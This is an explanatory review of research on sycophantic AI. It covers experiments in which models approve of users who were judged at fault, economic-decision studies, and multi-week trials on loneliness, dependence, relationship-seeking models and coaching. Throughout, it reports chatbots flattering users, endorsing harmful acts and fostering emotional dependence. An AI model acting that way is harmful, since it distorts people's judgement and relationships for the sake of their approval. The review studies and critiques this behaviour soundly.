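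The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The danger therefore depends largely on how a developer defines a supportive answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though they had not tested whether this would keep a model both warm and honest.

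## Experiments on a single conversation: what agreeable advice does to judgement

Training can leave a model too ready to agree, but how much harm this does depends on how people respond to its advice. The results of two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, people who discussed a quarrel with an approving AI became more certain that they had been right. In the other, people who discussed an economic decision with an agreeable AI moved away from the choice they had been leaning towards.

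### How often models take the user's side

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon published the study of quarrels, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They ran the models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in 2025.

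Their measure, the action endorsement rate, is the share of replies that approve of the user's action, counting only replies that take an explicit stance on it. GPT-4o sorted the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers used three sets of messages. The first contained requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer from a Reddit user or a newspaper columnist. The second contained posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers included only posts whose writers had been voted at fault. The third contained sentences about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pretending to have posted some documents earlier.

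| Messages | Number | Models' average endorsement rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Posts whose writer readers had blamed | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts | 6,560 | 47% | not measured |

The 49% gap between models and people in the article's summary is in percentage points, though it sounds like a relative increase. A rate 49% higher than the human rate of 39% would be 58%, and no model scored below 77% on the requests for advice. The counts in an earlier version of the paper give an average of 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and matches the figure for these requests in the article's main text. The models' rate was more than double the human one, so reading the 49% as a relative increase underestimates the gap.

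However, the measure excludes most of the replies. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of replies to the requests for advice took no explicit stance, compared with 68% of human answers. The researchers excluded these because annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. When all replies are counted, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and people 12%, though Mistral-7B and Qwen approved no more often than people did. The models explicitly disapproved only 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people.

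The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose them. In one post, a visitor to a park without bins had hung bags of rubbish on a tree. The top commenter explained that the park expects people to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable". A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would also have excused about half of these writers, so the 51% alone does not show whether the models were lenient or judged poorly. Leniency is the likelier explanation because the models were also reluctant to criticise when responding to the advice requests.

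The result for harmful acts is the weakest of the three. Endorsement rates ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, with no human comparison. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit stance, which made up 92% of GPT-5's replies. Counting every reply, the models explicitly endorsed about one statement in ten. The statements were single sentences cut out of longer posts, so it was often unclear what the writer wanted from a reply.

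Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng pointed out that highly rated comments and expert answers may not resemble everyday conversation, where people also flatter each other (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play, such as adviser, editor or neutral outsider, and that users often expect several at once. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many people see AI as a neutral outsider. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They did not settle whether close friends would differ more or less from the models.

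Meng's objection has some merit, since someone who consults a chatbot about a row with her sister might otherwise have asked a friend, who would probably have been kinder than a Reddit forum. But a friend usually knows the sister and may have to face her afterwards. The objection also applies only to the claim that models flatter more than people do, not to the experiments on how flattery affects people.

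### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants read a Reddit post about a conflict and imagined they had written it. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each of the four posts used, while GPT-4o had excused the writer. In one post, a man spending Christmas at his brother's home tells his parents and siblings that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday.

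Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a disapproving one that GPT-4o had written using the human commenters' arguments. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing something about themselves.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. They told it to be polite and empathetic in both cases.

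| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with the stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The table compares people who received approval with people who received disapproval. In the live chats, for example, people's average rating of how right they were was about 5.2 with the approving AI and 4.2 with the disapproving one. The effect was smallest in the experiment closest to real use, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read. In the messages participants wrote, about 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared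 with 50% of those who had received approval.

A warm tone made no detectable difference to either rating. In the first experiment, some participants read replies rewritten in the voice of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", and others read the plain versions. The estimated effect was under 0.2 points on both scales, and the margins of error rule out anything much above half a point. This is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models for warmth makes them less accurate and more sycophantic, because such training changes what a model tells people, while Cheng and colleagues changed only the style of the replies.

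Knowing that the adviser was an AI did not protect people either. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants who thought the adviser was human trusted it more, rated the same reply more highly and were keener to ask again. But approval shifted both groups' views of the conflict by a similar amount. Labelling advice as AI-written may therefore lower people's opinion of it without reducing its influence.

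Approval had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. But the researchers did not assign that belief at random, and people may call advice objective because it has already convinced them. In the live chats, 7% of those who talked to the approving AI and 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one spontaneously described it as unbiased or objective, so few in either group seem to have noticed that it had taken a side in advance.

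Participants also rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments for which the article gives percentages, they rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to fix the problem and call on regulators to require audits of models before release. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, also interprets the findings as showing that sycophantic AI distorts social judgement and behaviour.

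These experiments do not show what would have happened without any AI, because no participant thought about the conflict alone. None talked to a neutral adviser either. Cheng and colleagues considered including neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. Without either comparison, the difference between the two groups could come from the approving AI making people more self-righteous, the disapproving AI making them doubt themselves, or both. The approving AI is at least realistic. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, the models' endorsement rates were much closer to the approving AI's than to the disapproving AI's.

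It is also unclear which group in the live chats ended up with the better judgement. The researchers asked for mild, ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, in which reasonable people could support either side. The disapproving AI condemned the user regardless, so some participants may have left feeling guilty about something that needed no apology. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that approval misleads people, because in those cases an independent crowd had judged the writer to be wrong.

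### Thirty economic decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon, includes the missing comparison with no AI. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 US adults, each of whom made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The set came from an earlier economics project, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick decisions to suit a particular result. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, and choosing how much of a competition winner's prize to give to the loser. Twenty-four of the 30 could affect the participant's own pay or someone else's.

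For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. In one task, they had to decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The experimenters would double whatever they sent, with a 10% chance that it would be lost. Once participants had stated a leaning, the computer assigned them to no chat, a chat with a baseline AI or a chat with a more sycophantic one. They then made their final choice. Chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The two versions of the AI had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

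The baseline AI was clearly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations relevant to the 30 decisions and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which came up in each conversation. The baseline AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. It also tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

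If such advice entrenches people, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart than they would have without it. Conlon and Schwardmann call this distance polarisation. They measured the AI's effect on it by subtracting its effect on people leaning down (towards sending less, for instance) from its effect on people leaning up, in standard deviations of the choices made without a chat:

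$$\Delta = -0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216$$

After the chat, people leaning up chose somewhat lower and people leaning down chose somewhat higher. The two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and the baseline AI closed about a fifth of that gap. The estimated effect on polarisation was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only evidence of an increase came from a task about the price of coffee, and it was borderline statistically significant.

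The 0.22 figure is probably a little too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and in such tasks even random changes of mind bring the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced those choices with participants' confidence in each option, the average effect fell to 0.13.

A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, since someone who sends a stranger $1 instead of $3 has not corrected a mistake. Tasks with a right answer, such as the tax bill, where errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, give better evidence that the advice helped. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its bias. A person leaning one way has probably overlooked points on the other side, so even a minority of opposing points can move them. The researchers found little support for other explanations, such as extra time to think or a backlash against obvious flattery.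 If flattery had backfired, more flattery should have moved people further from their leaning, but it did the opposite.

The more sycophantic AI made 77% of its points in support of the participant's leaning, and its advice had almost no effect on polarisation compared with no chat (−0.03 standard deviations). The extra flattery had cancelled the baseline AI's benefit. The more sycophantic version also reduced errors by less than the baseline did, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and it made participants more certain of their choices. For coaching, this may be the study's most worrying result, because a client with unearned confidence in a plan has less reason to check it with anyone else.

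Most experts surveyed did not expect the baseline result. Before seeing it, 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields read a description of the experiment and predicted the outcome. About 85% correctly predicted that the AI would be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to increase polarisation, and only 10% expected a reduction as large as the one observed. Six of them predicted both that the advice would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would counteract this.

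To see whether their AI was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline AI, and none was as sycophantic as the stronger version. Models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more sycophancy. These results are reassuring about economic advice but are weaker evidence about coaching or care, where people bring grievances and fears. They also cover only each model's first reply.

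Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline AI, by less than a tenth of a point on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that more flattery always attracts more users. Meng raised the worry that reducing sycophancy could make an AI seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use, but a reduction seems to do no harm, at least at the upper end of the range.

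### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their headlines do, because they answer different questions. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares a mildly sycophantic AI with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared two chatbots, which is the closest they come to Cheng's comparison, and the result was similar. The more sycophantic chatbot left opposing groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the baseline chatbot did. Both studies found that more agreement keeps people closer to where they started. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an ordinary chatbot is better or worse than none, and for economic decisions it was better.

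The effect sizes still differ greatly. In Cheng's live chats, approval moved people's sense of being right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the published margins of error, and their willingness to repair the relationship by about half that. In Conlon and Schwardmann's economic study, the extra sycophancy moved the average participant by about 0.09 standard deviations. Much of the difference probably arises because Cheng's two chatbots took opposite sides, while Conlon and Schwardmann's differed only in how strongly they leaned towards the user.

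Participants also had little at stake, which limits what the results show about real decisions. Rating oneself as more in the right straight after being told so has no consequences, and someone who tells a researcher she won't apologise may still apologise the next day. In the economic tasks, a careless choice could cost participants money, but only a few dollars. Neither study measured real apologies or large financial decisions. Both were also limited to a single sitting, so they cannot show whether the effects build up with repeated use.

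The subject of the conversation may be the factor that matters most for relational work, but it also has the least evidence. An AI can have better information than the user about tax schedules or probability, which can correct a mistake even when it comes with flattery, but its only information about a quarrel is what one party has told it. People also have more at stake in a quarrel, because admitting fault hurts their self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann's results don't support this explanation, since they found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer. But their moral tasks mostly concerned small sums and strangers, which pose little threat to anyone's self-image, and they accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is involved.

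PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political opinions. People discussed issues such as gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views or one told to challenge them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, who cite what appears to be the same work by Steve Rathje and colleagues, the ordinary chatbots did not affect attitudes, but the validating and challenging ones sometimes did. Because people identify with their politics, this is some evidence that ordinary chatbots need not entrench views that matter to people. It also suggests that experiments using specially instructed chatbots can exaggerate the effects of ordinary ones.

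Both main studies suggest that an adviser's choice of content matters more than its tone. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone modestly affected people's trust in the AI but not their judgement of the conflict. Their approving AI raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten replies, far less often than the disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting points best predicted the effect on choices, followed by agreement and then flattery. An AI coach that never mentions the rent could therefore mislead the café owner even in a neutral tone, while one that calls her plan brave and then asks about the rent may do her more good than harm.

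No experiment described here compares people in a real personal conflict who use an ordinary chatbot with people who use none. It is therefore still unknown whether someone who takes a family quarrel to an AI comes away with worse judgement than if she had thought it over alone. The AI would probably tell her less about the other side than an impartial stranger would.

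## Trials over weeks: personal advice and companionship

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel may do so again after the next one, and over time this could change her relationships with the people she used to confide in. Studies of single conversations cannot detect such a change, but since 2025 several research groups have run randomised trials lasting from a few days to about a month. Most found small changes in how people feel about AI and about one another, and little or no change in well-being.

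### Three weeks of agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on flattery. It reports five studies with 3,075 US adults, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. Three of the researchers also ran the experiments on training models to be warm. The sycophantic AI was GPT-4o with instructions to agree with the user and support their views. The neutral AI was also GPT-4o, but it wrote each reply without those instructions and then removed any validating language. Both versions had the same instructions about tone, so the comparison isolates the effect of agreement better than one between an approving and a disapproving AI.

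The first two studies examined why flattery might compete with friendship. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would want various kinds of support from either someone close to them or an AI. They wanted more emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths) from people, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations, but wanted information about equally from both. In the other, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two AIs. They rated the sycophantic AI 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on esteem support, the two kinds that people in the first study preferred to get from someone close to them, but no higher on information.

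In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally consult, talked to an AI instead, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). The researchers did not check whether the conversations took place.

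The main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers gave each participant a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or none. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In every topic, the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, so uncritical support could do harm. The table compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. Cohen's $d$ is the size of the difference in standard deviations.

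| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI | Primary outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close people over the AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale ($d$ = 0.19) | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference ($d$ = −0.08) | Yes |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference ($d$ = 0.01) | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference ($d$ = 0.06) | Yes |
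| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 ($d$ = 0.20) | No, exploratory |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference ($d$ = −0.03) | No |

Only one of the four primary outcomes changed. The drop in satisfaction, which forms part of the paper's title, was a small, exploratory finding that needs replication. A randomly chosen person from the neutral-AI group would be more satisfied than one from the flattering-AI group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the type of AI made no difference. The questions about satisfaction were in the weekly surveys, which participants without an AI did not complete, so the trial cannot show whether flattery made people less satisfied or the neutral AI made them more satisfied.

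The shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then held roughly constant, so they did not drift steadily away from their friends. Their feeling that the AI understood them did grow, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Participants with the neutral AI felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the difference was 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends, and in their statistical model the smaller difference accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This explanation is plausible, but such models rely on correlations between people's answers, so they cannot establish the cause.

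The researchers ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people to test a simpler explanation, that flattery turns users against the people they complain about. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to the neutral one. This makes it somewhat more likely that the disapproving AI produced part of the large effect in Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. But the two experiments measured different things, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming the other side more.

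Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use AI. They found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with few social ties or high trust in AI, so neither group appears to have been affected much more than average. But the argument depends on the effects lasting or growing, and three weeks is too short to show either.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people act on a chatbot's advice. In the study, 2,302 UK residents talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. So did 60% of the control group, which suggests that people say yes to this question easily.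 People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. Those who had discussed their problems ended up with no better well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. The advice was mostly safe, but without the researchers' filter, 22 participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply.

### Loneliness and time with other people

In the first large trial of everyday chatbot use, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes nine conditions, each pairing one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

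Over the month, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The differences between conditions were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people using either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 lower than those using text, after adjusting for time spent. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 higher than those who could talk about anything.

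The trial's best-known result is that heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with one.

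Following people for longer has not settled whether using chatbots for company leads to loneliness or results from it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They answered four surveys over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, greater use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The study is weak evidence of harm because its result depends so much on the questionnaire.

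Taking AI away from existing users is a better way to find out how it affects them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person (by 0.18). Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

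Flattery probably doesn't explain this result, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. More likely, the AI had been answering questions that people would otherwise have asked a colleague or a friend. About 8% of those who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks described this, although 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in time spent with others, but they could have missed such an effect because both groups they compared were using AI.

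Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may expect to feel better, which could explain the difference in loneliness. The lack of any improvement in mood counts against that explanation but does not rule it out. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. This later figure is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group.

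Other trials have tested AI as company for lonely people, and some found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), adds that the relief was greater than from watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about the same as from talking to a human stranger. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being, compared with students without the app.

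Two trials lasting two to three weeks were less encouraging. At the University of British Columbia, 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. The paired students had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage over the chatbot.

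*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, and those who most wanted company were most likely to see it that way. The study did not assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so these differences may reflect who tends to notice an effect rather than what causes one.

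The evidence for older people is thinner still. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Isolation, loneliness and depression all improved in that group relative to the other half. But when *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants in total, the estimate for loneliness ranged from a very large benefit (−2.57 standard deviations) to a large harm (+1.23), which is too imprecise to show whether the agents help or harm.

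Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies compared the AI with different alternatives and measured loneliness at different times. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an hour without making someone less lonely two weeks later, and it may be better than being alone but worse than talking to another student. For a first-term student surrounded by other newcomers, an AI friend is a poor substitute for getting to know them, but a housebound person with few visitors might gain more from one.

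### When the AI seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. This behaviour is closer to warmth than to sycophancy.

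A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the model more relationship-seeking when added to these representations and colder when subtracted. They could adjust the strength of this effect by multiplying the vector by a number, $\lambda$. They used five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, from the coldest at $\lambda = -1$ to the most relationship-seeking at $\lambda = +1$. In a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation.

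In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the cold ones. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Over the month they still reported more sadness when those conversations ended (6 points) and, at the end of the month, more intention to seek AI companionship in future (5.8 points). Emotional and social health did not differ. People who discussed emotional topics finished the month with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

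The paper describes this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction, and classifies 23% of participants as showing signs of it. About a quarter of people would fit this description if liking and sadness each went up or down at random, so that figure means little by itself. The comparison between groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the relationship-seeking model was combined with emotional topics. But sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending.

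Emotional dependence was also low in the MIT and OpenAI trial, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. But a later analysis of that trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that after a month of daily personal conversations, participants' preference for discussing personal issues with a human had fallen by 10.3% and their preference for an AI had risen by 11.6%. Non-personal conversations made little difference.

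This agrees with the shift towards AI advice in the three-week flattery trial, although nobody had told ChatGPT to flatter or comfort these users. Finding out that an AI is a good listener may be enough to cause such a shift. Shi and colleagues argue that one good experience leads to the next, so that people come to depend on AI without intending to. However, the group that had personal conversations ended the month slightly less emotionally dependent than the group that could talk about anything, so people can evidently prefer an AI for certain conversations without needing it.

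Memory seems to have a limited effect on how people feel about an AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Some talked to a version that remembered previous days, some to one that had a profile of them from a survey, and some to one with no personal information. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the model. In a pilot for the five-day trial, the model sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this, a correction that commercial products may not have had.

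### Whether people prefer to be flattered

If users reliably preferred flattery, companies would have a lasting reason to supply it. In the last of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, which were unlabelled, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Results from other experiments seem to conflict on how much flattery people want.

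| Experiment | What people compared | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving AI | More trust in the approving one and more willingness to return |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Mildly or strongly sycophantic AI | Slightly less demand for the strongly sycophantic one |
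| Kirk and colleagues | Five degrees of relationship-seeking | Most liking for a moderate degree |

These results are compatible if people like affirmation up to a point and then find it excessive. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. The experiments in which people preferred flattery compared it with an AI that disapproved of the user or had all validation removed, which would be below that point. The experiment in which people preferred less flattery added more of it to a chatbot that was already sycophantic. None of the three measured appeal across the full range of affirmation. Kirk and colleagues did this for relationship-seeking, and found that appeal peaked at about $\lambda = 0.5$ and then fell. By their estimate, the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28.

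What people want from the conversation probably also affects which AI they prefer, and the same person might want sympathy about a divorce but candour about a pension. Participants who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice objective. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had no troubles to confide, so they had more reason to value useful advice than being understood.

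It is less clear whether people come to like flattery less with use. The appeal of relationship-seeking did fade, which suggests that ratings from first encounters overstate what users will want a month later. But in the three-week advice trial, people continued to find the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one, and its lead in making them feel understood grew. People may tire of simulated friendship sooner than of agreement. To test this, researchers would have to vary agreement in steps, as Kirk and colleagues varied relationship-seeking, and let people choose again after several months.

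If current models are near the bliss point, companies have little commercial reason to make them either more or less flattering. The 54.6% suggests that a company selling personal advice would lose some customers to a more flattering rival if it removed all validation. A coach that kept the sympathy and dropped only the unwarranted agreement might lose fewer, but none of these trials offered people that choice. The 54.6% also does not show that people want more flattery than they already get, because an ordinary chatbot was not among the choices.

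## Trials of AI coaches and therapists

People hire a coach to reach a goal and see a therapist to get better, and researchers can check whether they did. Trials of coaching and therapy are therefore a good place to look for harm from an AI's agreeableness. Making an AI less agreeable could also do the most harm in these services, because clients who get on well with their coach or therapist tend to have better results.

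### Whether the relationship does the work

Researchers usually measure the working alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory, a 1989 questionnaire. Clients rate statements such as "I believe my coach is genuinely concerned for my welfare". Passmore, Tee and colleagues (2025), in *Human coaches and AI coaching agents*, cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.64 between clients' alliance ratings and the benefits of coaching, which means the alliance accounts for about 10% to 41% of the variation in results.

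Researchers disagree about whether the alliance causes the benefit. *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (Barger, 2025) describes research in which clients' ratings of the alliance barely changed over a series of sessions. This suggests that the questionnaire partly measures a client's general ability to form good relationships. People with that ability may also be better at reaching their goals, whoever coaches them.

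The evidence from therapy is somewhat stronger. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, cite studies in which a patient's therapeutic alliance improved and their symptoms then eased by the next session, even after allowing for the effect of feeling better on the alliance. In their own trial, patients with a stronger alliance went on to improve more, while improvement did not predict a stronger alliance later. But the trial was too small to separate changes within a patient from differences between patients, so the result could simply reflect that some patients are more likely both to form a strong alliance and to improve.

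If the bond does contribute, a developer who stops a chatbot's flattery by making it curt could also make the treatment less effective. But training models to sound warm made them less accurate. None of the coaching and therapy trials described here varied an AI's warmth to measure the effect on results. The closest evidence is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which relationship-seeking models left people's emotional health no better than cold ones did, but those people had not come for treatment.

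Good therapy involves challenge as well as support. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), therapists ask questions that lead patients to test their own gloomy conclusions, and set exercises in which patients face what they fear. Suppose a man with social anxiety says his colleagues despise him and he will skip the office party. A chatbot that tells him he is right to protect himself may comfort him for the evening, but it also endorses the belief he sought therapy for. A therapist would take his distress seriously, ask what his colleagues had actually done, and perhaps agree a plan with him to stay at the party for twenty minutes.

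Coaches also need to challenge people. Many coaches rely on goal-setting theory, which holds that goals should be specific and hard enough to stretch people, and that people need regular feedback on their progress. A coach who praises an easy goal or forgets to ask about last week's task neglects part of the job. Trust helps, because clients are more likely to answer awkward questions honestly if they think the coach is on their side.

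### Human coaches against chatbots

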